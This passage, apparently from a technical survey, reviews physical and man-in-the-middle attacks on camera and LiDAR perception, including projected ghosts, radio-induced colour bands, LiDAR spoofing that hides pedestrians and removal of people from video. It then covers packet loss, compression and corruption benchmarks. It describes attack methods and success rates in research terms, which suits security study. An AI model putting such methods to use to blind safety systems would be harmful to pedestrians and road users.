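In an outdoor test, the camera sat on a car's bonnet near a stop sign, with the projector at the kerb about four metres away. The attack never worked at noon. It succeeded in 51% of trials at dusk and 42.9% at night, when it turned "stop" into "yield" every time. These rates depend on good alignment, because the ghost has to cover the sign almost completely. If the car were moving, the attacker would have to track the camera accurately, or the pattern would hit the sign only occasionally. A fixed camera above a pedestrian crossing would not need to be tracked, though sunlight would still be a problem.

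### Coloured bands from electromagnetic interference

*Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that used radio waves to alter a camera's pictures without adding light to the scene. The cable between the image sensor and the computer picked up the interference, and semi-transparent red, green and blue bands appeared across the image. The researchers think the signal probably affects the pixel readings before the converter digitises them, but they have not established the exact mechanism.

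The researchers could make the bands denser or sparser by changing the injected signal, but they could not draw a chosen shape and did not tune the bands to fool any particular detector. An attacker's control depends on the type of image sensor. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work on CCD sensors, which are still common in science and industry, in which attackers controlled individual pixels precisely enough to insert false objects. The CMOS sensors that most cameras now use are harder to manipulate, and the coloured bands came from a CMOS sensor.

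The researchers used the camera to record 93 street scenes shown on a screen, with and without interference. They labelled the people, vehicles and traffic lights by hand and ran six object detectors on the images. In the table, recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct.

| Detector | Recall, clean | Recall, with bands | Precision, clean | Precision, with bands |
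|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (nano) | 71.9% | 51.3% | 75.3% | 62.8% |
| YOLOv8 (nano) | 75.0% | 55.5% | 73.6% | 81.0% |
| YOLOv10 (nano) | 77.4% | 60.7% | 74.5% | 66.7% |
| YOLO11 (nano) | 70.9% | 55.0% | 78.4% | 67.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 74.2% | 73.5% | 50.1% | 49.2% |
| DETR | 74.5% | 70.2% | 30.7% | 28.4% |

The four YOLO models, small versions built for speed, lost between 16 and 21 percentage points of recall, while Faster R-CNN lost less than one point and DETR about four. The bands mainly made detectors miss objects. YOLOv8's precision rose, so a larger share of the detections it still made were correct. The experiment cannot show whether the YOLO models lost more recall because of their size or their design. The transmitter was also only a few centimetres from an exposed camera cable.

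### False and missing points in LiDAR

LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. If a pulse leaves at time τ₀ and its echo arrives at τ₁, the distance is

R = ½ · c · (τ₁ − τ₀)

where c is the speed of light. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, a billionth of a second, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means an object 30 metres away. By repeating the measurement in many directions, the sensor builds up a point cloud, a three-dimensional map made of separate points.

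An attacker who sends a false pulse 100 nanoseconds after the real one leaves can create a point at 15 metres, even if nothing is there. The sensor assigns the point to whichever direction it is measuring at that moment, so the attacker also controls direction through timing. The attack in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) used this control to imitate a vehicle five to eight metres ahead of the victim's car.

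An attacker can instead hide a real object by firing pulses so rapidly that they drown out the genuine echoes. The sensor then reports random distances across part of its view, and the points that outlined a pedestrian disappear into the noise. The attacker doesn't need to know when the sensor fires and doesn't choose where the random points go.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on a moving car. Earlier experiments had mostly used stationary sensors, and the fastest target had moved at 5 km/h. A person drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR along a private road at up to 60 km/h, towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. A roadside device tracked the sensor from about 110 metres away and aimed laser pulses at it.

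At 60 km/h, the rapid-pulse attack hid the pedestrian from the detector in at least 96% of measurements until the car was 20 metres away. The researchers give 20 metres as the braking distance at that speed, excluding the driver's reaction time. Between 10 and 20 metres, the attack hid the pedestrian in 85% of measurements. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time from 10 to 40 metres away, so the attack caused these failures.

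Some recent LiDARs use pulse fingerprinting, sending pulses in pairs with a varying gap and rejecting echoes with the wrong spacing. Sato and colleagues designed a second removal attack to get past this check. In stationary tests, it removed at least 96% of the points in the targeted part of the view. On the road at 60 km/h, it hid the pedestrian every time beyond 40 metres, but only half the time between 20 and 30 metres. The attack seems to have made little or no difference at that closer range, because the detector found the pedestrian in only 49% of measurements there even without an attack.

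To add false points, the attacker has to predict exactly when and where the sensor will fire. On an older sensor with a predictable scan, Sato and colleagues created a false wall that averaged about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 metres from it. Many newer sensors vary their timing at random, which defeats this method. Manufacturers introduced random timing and fingerprinting to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another, so the protection against attackers is a side effect.

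Radio waves can affect LiDAR too. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) injected more than 16,000 false points into a widely used sensor by disturbing its receiving circuit, compared with fewer than 3,000 in the best earlier laser attack. The attack could also make real points disappear by interfering with internal monitors, such as the temperature sensor, so that the LiDAR's fault detection treated valid measurements as unreliable. Interference with the part that tracks the rotating beam made some LiDAR models shut down until somebody restarted them.

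### Searching within physical limits

A pixel budget describes these attacks badly because it excludes changes that a sticker on the lens can make and allows changes that it cannot. In one of their illustrations, Li and colleagues use dots with a maximum opacity of 30%. Such a dot can shift a colour value by up to 76 brightness levels, while the usual budget for small images allows eight. Yet the sticker cannot brighten one pixel and darken its neighbour, which the budget permits everywhere in the image. A classifier could therefore withstand every perturbation within the budget, most of which could never pass through a lens, and still fail on the dotted image.

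Man and colleagues did not require the perturbation to be small, because people do not usually inspect the images. They still kept it as small as they could, because a stronger pattern takes more light and is easier to notice. A LiDAR perturbation is difficult even to measure. Points appear and disappear, so the clean and altered point clouds may have different numbers of points, which rules out simple subtraction.

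Researchers get around this by searching over the physical signal directly. If s stands for the quantities the attacker controls, and T(x, s) for the data the sensor produces when signal s acts on scene x, the attacker's problem becomes:

maximise L(θ, T(x, s), y) over every signal s the attacker can produce

As before, L is the model's loss, θ its parameters and y the correct answer. For the sticker, s is the positions and colours of the dots, and for GhostImage, s is the brightness of each cell in the projected grid. If T is a smooth formula and attackers know the model's internals, they can use the gradient methods from pixel-level attacks. Otherwise, according to Xiao and colleagues, they try a grid of possible signals or use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial based on the results so far.

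The search works only if T describes the equipment accurately. *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2023) placed a transparent display in front of a camera and showed that a pattern computed for the digital image changes when it passes through real optics. The display's colours do not match the camera's sensitivity, the pattern is too close to be in focus, and the camera adjusts exposure and contrast. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the picture the camera would record, then searched for patterns that worked across simulated changes in distance, angle and lighting.

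The display can also change its pattern, unlike a sticker. A second sensor identifies the object coming into view, and the display shows a pattern prepared for that type of object.

These methods give more realistic results than a pixel budget, but they offer no comparable guarantee. A pixel budget at least specifies which perturbations are allowed, whereas a failed physical attack may mean only that T was inaccurate. What attackers can produce also changes as equipment improves. The simulated sticker attack was still getting stronger at ten dots, and Sato and colleagues raised the top speed at which a LiDAR had been successfully attacked from 5 to 60 km/h. A test based on today's physical limits can therefore go out of date, while a test at 8/255 avoids this problem because its limit doesn't depend on equipment.

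### Before the first digital check

The best reason to take this attacker seriously is that the false signal enters before any digital security check can examine the data. If the camera above the crossing cryptographically signed every frame, the signature would prove that nobody had altered the frame afterwards. It would be just as valid if the frame already contained a ghost or a coloured band. Man and colleagues make the same point about authentication and access control, which an attack at the source also bypasses.

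Earlier electromagnetic attacks on CMOS cameras produced purple stripes by making the camera lose data packets between the sensor and the computer, which a system could in principle detect. Zhang and colleagues' attack produces coloured bands without packet loss, so the computer receives a complete, correctly formatted image with the wrong colours.

However, an attack can bypass the security checks and still fail to fool the model. Xiao and colleagues note that neural networks often tolerate noisy or partly corrupted data, and that many conventional sensor attacks have little effect on a recognition system's output. Faster R-CNN's recall, for example, was nearly unchanged. They also warn that researchers tend to choose threat models that favour the attack. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving vehicles' perception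 and found that most targeted a single sensor and that real-world testing was limited.

A system can also check whether the data are plausible, which a signature doesn't do. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes the false points from a rapid-pulse attack as statistically indistinguishable from real ones within the point cloud. Sato and colleagues nevertheless expect the attack to be easy to detect, because the cloud as a whole has a distinctive random pattern. Both claims can be true, since a system might recognise that its LiDAR is under attack and still be unable to tell which points are real, or whether there is a pedestrian behind the noise.

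## The attacker between the sensor and the model

An attacker with access to the data path can read each frame, change it in any way and pass it on, without having to get a signal through a lens or a laser receiver. That access could come from a device on the camera cable, malware on the roadside computer, or control of a network link that carries the video.

Researchers who plan for this attacker treat noise as one option among several. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) defines a single attack on the link between the camera and the preprocessing software, and lists added noise, blur and complete replacement with synthetic frames as variants. The attack typically needs little computing power and leaves the system's frame rate close to normal. Gupta and Passerone similarly list eavesdropping, replay and data manipulation as the common forms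 of man-in-the-middle attack on vehicle vision. An attacker who could send the detector a picture of an empty crossing has no obvious reason to use faint noise instead.

### Who is watching

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that most research on defences against small perturbations did not address a realistic attacker. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had led the work on the fast gradient sign method. The paper sorts attackers by what they are free to submit to the model and looks for a real example of each kind.

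| Constraint | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person could detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any change that leaves its content recognisable | Pirates crop or re-film a boxing match to get it past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A banned visitor wears a disguise that has to fool a camera without alarming the guards |
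| Content-constrained input | Anything that delivers a required payload | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The small-noise budget fits the first row best, though not well. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but it is a large change in any of the usual norms. Gilmer and colleagues found no product or service whose attacker had to stay within that row. They also point out that the constraint depends on who is present. If no guards watch the entrance, the banned visitor no longer needs to look natural and belongs in the last row.

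These examples mostly concern people who stage or submit an input. The argument applies even more directly to an attacker who can rewrite frames between a camera and a detector. If no person or automated check examines those frames, the attacker has no reason to keep the change small.

A model that withstands small noise may not withstand this attacker. Gilmer and colleagues tested a model trained with Mądry and colleagues' method on handwritten digits, where no attack had yet defeated the method within its noise limit. They changed the background pixels by any amount but left the strokes of each digit alone. A person could still read the digits, but the model's accuracy fell to zero.

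The paper also describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the model to make an ordinary mistake. Training a model to resist noise often makes it less accurate on clean images, which makes this attack easier. Goodfellow partly disagreed with his co-authors, and argued in a separate subsection that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and reuse them against other models. Gradient-based noise is well suited to all three.

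Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less visible change can be useful, because the attacker can deny it more easily or keep using it longer. But they regard this as a preference, since an attacker who can't succeed with an invisible change can try a visible one.

The attacker may not have to be subtle even when somebody is watching. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) describes a video file that carries two streams, one hidden in the channel that normally stores transparency. The viewer sees a harmless video, while the detector's software discards the transparency channel and processes the attacker's frames. That attack needs a system that accepts uploaded files, so it wouldn't work on the camera at the pedestrian crossing. A simpler version might work there if the city sends the camera's stream both to the detector and to a control room. An attacker on the detector's branch could change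 anything without affecting the picture on the operator's screen.

### A device on the camera cable

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, added noise to a live camera feed by connecting a small device between a USB camera and the computer running the detector. The device reads each picture, adds a stored pattern and passes on the result, and it appears to the computer as an ordinary camera. Because the device changes pixel values directly, the pattern doesn't distort with distance or viewing angle as a printed one would.

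The attacker in this threat model needs access to the cable but not to the computer's operating system. The paper's conclusion goes further and says the attack assumes no access to the detection system. That is true of the equipment but misleading about what the attacker must know. Wu and colleagues compute the pattern from the detector's gradients, so their attacker must know the model's internals and have sample video to compute the pattern on.

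A detector of this type produces thousands of candidate boxes for each frame, and its software then discards most of them. Each candidate i has a confidence value cᵢ, for whether the box contains any object, and a set of class probabilities pᵢ. Wu and colleagues combine them into one number:

L = Σ σ(cᵢ) · σ(pᵢ)

The function σ maps any value into the range from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over all the candidates. In a fabrication attack, the attacker searches for noise that raises L, which fills the picture with false objects. In a vanishing attack, the noise lowers L and removes boxes. With the same equipment and almost the same calculation, an attacker can make the system either give a warning at an empty crossing or miss a pedestrian.

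The researchers used projected gradient descent over many frames to find a universal perturbation. They shrank the steps as the search went on, which kept later steps from undoing earlier ones.

### Why mean average precision is a poor measure

Researchers usually score detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which compares the detector's boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand. A perfect detector scores 1. Wu and colleagues give several reasons not to use it for attacks. Fabrication and vanishing attacks can both bring the score down to about zero, although they have opposite effects. The score can also stay at zero whether a false "dog" has a confidence of 60% or 99%, so it hides differences in strength between attacks. And it counts mistakes that the detector would have made on clean video:

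total error = (output under attack − clean output) + (clean output − correct answer)

Only the first bracket is the attacker's doing. Wu and colleagues replaced mAP with three measures:

- **Mean confidence variation** is the average change in the confidence values of all the candidate boxes.
- **Number of boxes** counts the detections left after the software has removed weak and duplicate ones.
- **Relative box variation** is the percentage of boxes that stay the same. When researchers compare the output with and without the noise, a low percentage means a successful attack.

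These measures describe a fabrication attack better than mAP does, but they still don't show whether the system would act dangerously, because one false box on the crossing may matter more than a hundred in the sky.

### Results in simulated driving

Wu and colleagues tested the universal perturbation on video from CARLA, a driving simulator. They recorded 30 seconds on each of seven maps, at ten frames per second, in varied weather and light. They computed the perturbation from the first map's video only, with a budget of ε = 8, and used it for fabrication.

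Under the new attack, the detector produced an average of 346 boxes per frame on the training map and between about 25 and 100 on the other six maps. An earlier attack method with the same budget produced fewer than four boxes per frame on every map. Under the new attack, 0.08% of the boxes on the training map matched the detector's clean output, as did between 0.3% and 11% on the other maps.

The pattern needed many passes through the training video before it worked across maps. After one pass, it produced 166 boxes per frame on the training map but fewer than seven on four of the other maps. After 100 passes, it produced about 25 or more on each of those four.

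The researchers also computed separate noise for each image. This version ran at 12.44 frames per second, which was fast enough for the ten-frame video, but it ran on a desktop graphics card. The small device on the cable has far less computing power, so the universal version suits it better.

The results are good evidence that one faint pattern can disrupt a detector across different streets and weather. They are weaker evidence that the attack could hide a pedestrian at the crossing, because the video was simulated and the numbers cover only false boxes, so they don't give a success rate for hiding a pedestrian. A person might not notice the noise, but the attack is still easy to detect, because even a crude check on the detector's output would flag 346 objects in one frame.

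### Video cut into clips

When a detector treats each frame separately, an attacker can attack each frame independently. Systems that recognise actions, such as a fall in a care home, take a short run of frames as one input. Li, Song and colleagues (2018), a different group from the one that made the lens stickers, showed why this makes live attacks harder in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*. Their attacker knows the model and its training data and can add noise to the stream, either as a man in the middle or through malware.

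The classifier under attack takes clips of 16 frames. An attacker can compute a different noise pattern for each position in the clip, but doesn't know where the classifier will start a clip. If it starts four frames later than expected, the frame meant to come fifth comes first, and its noise is wrong for that position. Many systems also use overlapping clips, so the same frame can be first in one clip and ninth in another.

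To measure how much a frame's position matters, Li and colleagues computed noise for the same frame at different positions. The correlation between the noise for positions five and nine was only 0.39, where 1 would mean identical patterns.

Their solution was to find a sequence of 16 patterns that works from any starting point. The attacker adds the sequence to the stream over and over:

… p₁₅, p₁₆, p₁, p₂, p₃ …

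A clip contains all 16 patterns in the same circular order wherever it begins. During the search, the researchers rotated the sequence by different amounts and adjusted it until every rotation fooled the classifier.

The researchers also wanted the attack to affect only the target action, a person applying lipstick. Ordinary universal noise made the classifier mislabel 84% of clips of that action, but it left only 45% of other actions correctly labelled, which an operator would soon notice. When the search also rewarded correct answers on the other actions, the classifier got 88% of them right and still mislabelled the target about 84% of the time. Those figures assume the attacker guessed the start of each clip correctly. The next table gives the average over all possible starting points, with and without the circular design.

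| Target action | Mislabelled, ordinary sequence | Mislabelled, circular sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick | 68.26% | 84% |
| Sliding a hand to the right | 52.42% | 85.14% |
| Shaking a hand | 57.78% | 79.03% |

Adding one identical pattern to every frame avoids the timing problem, because the attacker has no sequence to align. This did about as well as the circular sequence on the first two actions. On the third it fell to 70.92%, probably because the classifier relies more on movement to recognise that gesture. *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations against Real-time Video Classification Systems*, the version published in 2019, explains that a single pattern tends to turn an action into the most similar one, and works less well when no similar action exists.

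### Replaying old footage

Attackers replaced video long before anybody added computed noise to it. *SurFi* (2019), which proposes a way to detect such attacks, describes two public demonstrations on surveillance cameras. In 2013, researchers used a flaw in a camera's web interface to replace the live feed with a still picture, such as an empty lift. In 2015, another group looped a live feed by tapping the network cable without breaking the connection. Both attacks are meant to show a guard an ordinary scene while something else happens in front of the camera, so neither has to fool a machine-learning model.

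*A Study on Smart Online Frame Forging Attacks against Video Surveillance System* (2019) describes an automated version. Software on a compromised camera detects a chosen trigger, such as the arrival of an intruder, and plays back the most recent suitable recording with matching sound. Because the footage is recent, its lighting is more likely to match the current scene.

At a busy crossing, though, a loop removes or repeats everything, including cars an operator might be following, so an attacker who wants only one pedestrian to disappear has to edit the frame.

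### Pasting an empty road over a pedestrian

The object-removal attack by Hasan and colleagues, published in August 2026, does this in four stages:

1. A detector finds the people in the frame and draws a box around each.
2. The software searches backwards for the latest frame in which no detected person overlapped that box, and copies the background from it.
3. It pastes the background over the person and blends the edges into the surrounding picture.
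4. It repeats this for each person and passes on the rebuilt frame.

The attack worked best on video at 1280 by 720 pixels, with 97.59% fewer detections and 94.48% frame-level success. At 1920 by 1080, those figures fell to 91.21% and 88.96%. The detector found more people in the sharper frames, and the software left some of them in the picture because it had no clean background to copy.

The size of the change shows how differently a noise budget and a replacement attack work. Engineers often compare images by their peak signal-to-noise ratio, where MSE is the average squared change in a pixel value:

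PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

With one of the two detectors, the edited frames had a PSNR of about 40 decibels, or a typical change of 2.5 brightness levels over the whole picture. Noise that moved every value by eight levels would change the picture more on average, giving a PSNR of only 30. Inside the pasted boxes, however, the PSNR was 15.6, or a typical change of about 42 levels. An L∞ budget of eight therefore rules out the attack, although it permits the noise.

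Three publicly available tamper detectors did little better than chance at telling edited frames from real ones. Hasan and colleagues note that a detector trained on this kind of editing might do better. They sampled the frames two seconds apart, so they couldn't test whether the edits would flicker at normal speed, which could reveal the attack to a person.

In the fastest configuration, detecting people took about half of the 0.074 seconds spent on each frame. All of these results depend on the attacker already having access to the roadside computer or the video stream.

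### Choosing between noise and replacement

| | Fixed noise pattern | Pasted background | Replayed footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the victim's model | Its internals, or a model similar enough for the noise to transfer | None, if the attacker has a good detector | None |
| Work during the attack | Add stored numbers to each frame | Find people, search earlier frames, blend | Swap in stored frames |
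| What a person watching sees | The real scene, including the pedestrian | The current scene without the pedestrian | An earlier scene |
| Likely causes of failure | Later compression or resizing weakens the pattern | No clean background, or a person the attacker's detector missed | Light, weather or traffic that doesn't match the present |

For an attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian, replacement looks better than small noise in most respects. It requires no knowledge of the victim's model, and compression seems less likely to undo it. It also fools people, so an attacker won't necessarily keep the change small when somebody is watching. Small noise is useless against a watcher who is looking for pedestrians, because the pedestrian is still plainly visible. It helps only if the watcher checks that the video looks normal and leaves the detection to the machine.

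That is a plausible way to run a traffic control room, where one person may have to watch dozens of screens. There, noise has an advantage over looped footage because the cars keep moving and the clock on a nearby building stays right. Selective noise, such as that of Li and colleagues, also leaves most of the system's output normal.

*DFA*, by Nchelem, Singh and Mouratidis, offers some evidence that checks on the video can catch crude replacement more easily than gradual changes. The study ran three anomaly detectors on a camera feed altered by several attacks. The detectors flagged about 87% of replayed frames but only 10% of frames in which the attacker had slowly mixed old footage into the live picture. The exact figures deserve little weight because the paper's text and tables disagree in places. The experiment also measured only whether the detectors detected the tampering, and a half-faded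 pedestrian might escape a tamper check but still trigger a pedestrian warning.

Speed is a reason to choose noise only if the attacker needs the rest of the scene to stay live. Adding a fixed pattern is much faster than finding and erasing people, but an attacker who doesn't need a live scene can replay a stored frame, which is also fast.

Limited hardware can prevent an attacker from replacing part of an image with realistic content. A small device on a cable may not have room for a detector and a store of earlier frames, and some devices can't even add an arbitrary pattern. Wu and colleagues describe an attack by another team whose equipment could insert only single-coloured strips into a camera's data, so it couldn't have replaced a pedestrian with a convincing piece of road.

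An attacker with access further into the system may not need to alter the video. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* also includes an attack on the link after the model, where the attacker changes the steering commands directly. Altering the input makes more sense for an attacker who can reach only the camera side of the system, or who wants the failure to look like an ordinary detector mistake in the records.

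## Input noise as a data-quality fault

The camera at the crossing will send damaged video even when nobody is attacking it. Rain collects on the lens, the encoder discards detail, and the network loses packets. Engineers who take the reliability view treat this as a data-quality problem. They measure how often the input is bad and how much this reduces accuracy, build a system that tolerates bad input, and suspect an attacker only when ordinary faults can't explain what they see.

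Some of the degradation is deliberate, because mobile networks are often too slow to carry uncompressed video. A single full-HD colour camera running at 30 frames per second produces about 1.5 gigabits of raw data per second. In *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks*, Zhang, Sleder and colleagues (2026) measured upload speeds on commercial 5G networks in the United States and found them below 10 megabits per second in almost 70% of measurements and below 40 in 90%. *AdaptAV* (2026), on a system that sends driving video to the cloud, describes using H.264, a very common video codec, to shrink 286 gigabytes of recordings to 4.2 gigabytes.

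### How a lost packet damages a picture

A codec saves space by storing only some pictures in full. These are called keyframes, and the frames between them record differences from earlier frames. Chang and Fu (2022), in *Lost in Transmission*, studied what happens to machine-learning models when parts of such a stream go missing. The damage develops in stages:

1. The network drops a packet, so the receiver lacks part of a frame, or all of it if the frame was small.
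2. The receiver may ask for the packet again. For live video the replacement often comes too late, as Mortaheb, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semantic-Aware Neural Video Codec for Error-Resilient Low-Latency Transmission*.
3. The decoder fills the gap with a guess, for example by copying the same area from the previous frame.
4. The decoder applies the next frame's differences to this partly wrong picture. The error persists, and it shifts wherever the codec records movement.
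5. The next keyframe arrives intact, replaces the whole picture and ends the error.

Chang and Fu found what looks like this kind of damage in Kinetics-400, a widely used dataset of human-action videos. They checked 400 randomly chosen videos by eye and saw blocky patches on a baby's head, a person's hand and a wrestler's shadow. The patches moved with the action, which suggests damaged keyframes.

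Losing a small amount of data can also do disproportionate harm. *Tokenized Joint Source-Network Coding for Loss-Resilient Video Streaming* (2026) notes that the parts of a compressed video stream depend heavily on one another, so after a loss the decoder may be unable to use data that arrived intact, and sometimes it produces no picture at all.

The symptoms vary between systems. *Video QoE Metrics from Encrypted Traffic* (2025) reports tests in which packet loss caused freezes and a lower frame rate but hardly affected image quality. A detector that takes its input from such a receiver gets clear but outdated images.

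### One loss, up to 60 frames

Suppose the crossing's camera sends 30 frames per second with a keyframe every two seconds, so each keyframe starts a group of 60 frames. If the network drops part of the keyframe, the error can affect all 60. If it drops part of the 31st frame, the error can affect 30, and a loss in the last frame affects only that frame. Keyframes are larger and fill more packets, so random losses hit them more often than other frames. A car at 50 km/h travels about 28 metres in two seconds.

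Even a low loss rate can damage many of these groups. Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, put the needs of one camera at 8 megabits per second. With packets of 1,250 bytes, that is 800 packets per second, or 1,600 per group. If the network independently loses one packet in a thousand, the chance that a whole group arrives intact is

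0.999¹⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.20

so about four groups in five contain some damage. Often it covers only a small part of the picture, and the pedestrian may be somewhere else.

Real packet losses tend to come in runs. *Lightweight Generative Image Semantic Communication over Packet Erasure Channels* (2026) reproduces loss records from real mobile networks with a model that switches between good, intermediate and bad states. Its moderate case loses 13.8% of packets, in runs averaging 1.69 packets, and its severe case loses 32.3%, in runs averaging 2.71. At the same overall loss rate, longer runs leave more groups untouched and damage the others more heavily.

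An operator can limit the damage by sending keyframes more often. A keyframe every half second would cap the damage at 15 frames but require more bandwidth. The sender can also add redundant packets that let the receiver rebuild missing ones. According to *ResiComp* (2025), most real-time systems increase this redundancy only after losses have already affected some frames, because nobody can know the loss rate in advance.

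### Slow links and late frames

When a link slows down, the encoder has to compress more coarsely, reduce the resolution or send fewer frames. Lower resolution makes small objects harder to detect. In *Smart Surveillance* (2024), a small detector scored 27.6 out of 100 on aerial images at 1280 pixels and 16.3 at 640.

In their 5G study, Zhang and colleagues compressed the camera images from a driving dataset and ran a 3D object detector on them. Coarser compression reduced accuracy for every type of object, especially pedestrians and motorcycles, probably because the detector needs fine detail to find them. The test used only 81 samples, but the result is concerning for a system whose main job is to find pedestrians.

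O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues ran a similar test on 50 surveillance videos at five quality levels in *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems* (2022). A summary from Kinesense, where two of the researchers worked, *how video compression affects object detection in surveillance systems* (2024), concludes that detection can withstand moderate compression but that heavy compression impairs it, especially in complex scenes.

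Delay and jitter don't change the pixel values. Delay is the time a packet takes to arrive, and jitter is the variation in that time. If packets arrive unevenly, the picture freezes and then several frames arrive at once. A receiver can smooth this out by holding every frame briefly before releasing it, but this adds delay.

Fezeu and colleagues streamed recorded sensor data from a car over live 5G networks in Minneapolis. Frame delay rose by about 48% when the signal went from good to poor, and by up to 85% when the phone switched needlessly back and forth between cells. A camera on a pole would mostly avoid this switching. Delays also accumulated, so later frames were more likely to miss their deadlines. One camera was workable in most conditions, but the longest delays were still a safety concern.

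### What packet loss does to accuracy

Chang and Fu streamed test videos over a simulated link and varied the share of packets lost. The table shows the accuracy of an action-recognition model on two datasets and the score, out of 100, of a model that tracks one object through a video.

| Packets lost | Action recognition (HMDB51) | Action recognition (UCF101) | Object tracking (OTB-2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
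| None | 59.3% | 80.3% | 61.6 |
| 0.01% | 59.7% | 80.4% | 61.7 |
| 0.1% | 59.1% | 79.9% | 61.0 |
| 1% | 58.5% | 77.1% | 51.8 |
| 10% | 35.4% | 50.7% | 25.6 |
| 20% | 24.6% | 32.0% | 16.4 |

Losses of up to 0.1% made almost no difference. At 1%, the tracker's score fell by about ten points and the action model's by between one and three. The tracker has to locate its object in every frame, so a brief smear can make it lose the object permanently, whereas the action model gives one answer for the whole clip. A pedestrian detector falls between the two. It has to work on each frame, but if it treats frames separately, it should recover as soon as the picture clears.

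Chang and Fu also reproduced the measured properties of real connections. On a Wi-Fi link from Nepal to India, which lost 4.77% of packets and carried 0.57 megabits per second, the action model's accuracy on Kinetics-400 fell from 69.4% to 23.4%. On three wired links, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the clean result.

This kind of test can easily mislead, as some of the other scores show. The tracker's score rose to 91.3 when the researchers sent only the first fifth of a second of each video, because following an object for six frames is easy. The scores also leave out videos that became unreadable, and the results for segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to an object, come from a single clip. An operator who scores only the frames that arrive would make a similar mistake, because the score would leave out a pedestrian who crosses during a freeze.

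Object detectors can fail just as badly over a poor network link. *SkyHaul* (2020) tested detection on high-resolution video sent from drones, using the drones' own undamaged recordings as the standard. Accuracy was 97% over the network the paper proposes and as low as 10% over a rival design that lost frame data.

Gong, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Guess and Send*, simulated sending driving video over a fading radio link. When the average signal was only as strong as the noise, 52% of data blocks failed to arrive even with the strongest error correction they used. When the signal was ten times stronger, 7% failed. Their system sends features, the numbers a neural network extracts from a picture, instead of ordinary video, and predicts the ones that go missing. On the weaker signal it scored 47.5% at segmentation, 11.3 points more than H.264.

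### Corruption benchmarks

To compare models on natural corruption other than packet loss, researchers mostly use ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019, or tests modelled on it. Software adds the corruption to clean photographs, so every laboratory can test on the same images. *BIRD* (2025) lists 19 types in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each type comes in five strengths. Most studies use 15 of the types and keep the other four to check whether an improvement carries over to corruption the developers did not prepare for.

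The usual score is mean corruption error. It divides a model's error rate on each type of damage by that of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, and averages the results. A score of 100 means the model is as fragile as AlexNet, and lower is better. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 76.7 for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier from 2016, and 53.6 for ConvNeXt-base, from 2022.

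Yang and colleagues also tested detectors and segmentation models on damaged versions of two other datasets, COCO (everyday photographs) and Cityscapes (street scenes). Their training method favours internal features that stay stable when the image is damaged. The table gives scores out of 100 with and without this method.

| Model and dataset | Clean | Damaged | Clean, new method | Damaged, new method |
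|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 37.6 | 17.5 | 37.2 | 18.2 |
| YOLOv8 (small), COCO | 46.1 | 25.5 | 45.0 | 27.0 |
| Mask2Former, Cityscapes | 79.3 | 40.8 | 77.3 | 47.1 |

All three models lost close to half their score or more on damaged images, and the new method recovered only a small part of that. It also lowered scores on clean images by up to two points. *AR2* (2025), which repairs models after training, showed a similar trade-off on ImageNet-C. Corruption error improved by 10.1%, but the error rate on clean images rose from 22.4% to 24.5%.

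Training on a large, varied image collection does not solve the problem by itself. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, averaged 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C, ranging from 13.0% on one type of noise to 55.0% on changes in brightness. Letting the model adapt during the test added 0.6 points. CLIP dates from 2021, and most models in these recent papers are small or several years old, so the scores probably understate what the best current systems can do.

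A bigger doubt is whether results on artificially damaged images predict results in real conditions. Yang and colleagues' method improved six segmentation models by 3 to 6.3 points on artificially damaged street scenes. On photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness, four of the six changed by 0.3 points or less, and Mask2Former, which had gained the most, got slightly worse. Darkness was by far the hardest condition, with Mask2Former scoring 25.5 at night and 63.0 in fog.

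ImageNet-C is also of little use for measuring the effects of packet loss. Chang and Fu point out that the damage in its images looks consistent across the whole picture, whereas network damage is patchy and changes from frame to frame.

### The case for starting with faults

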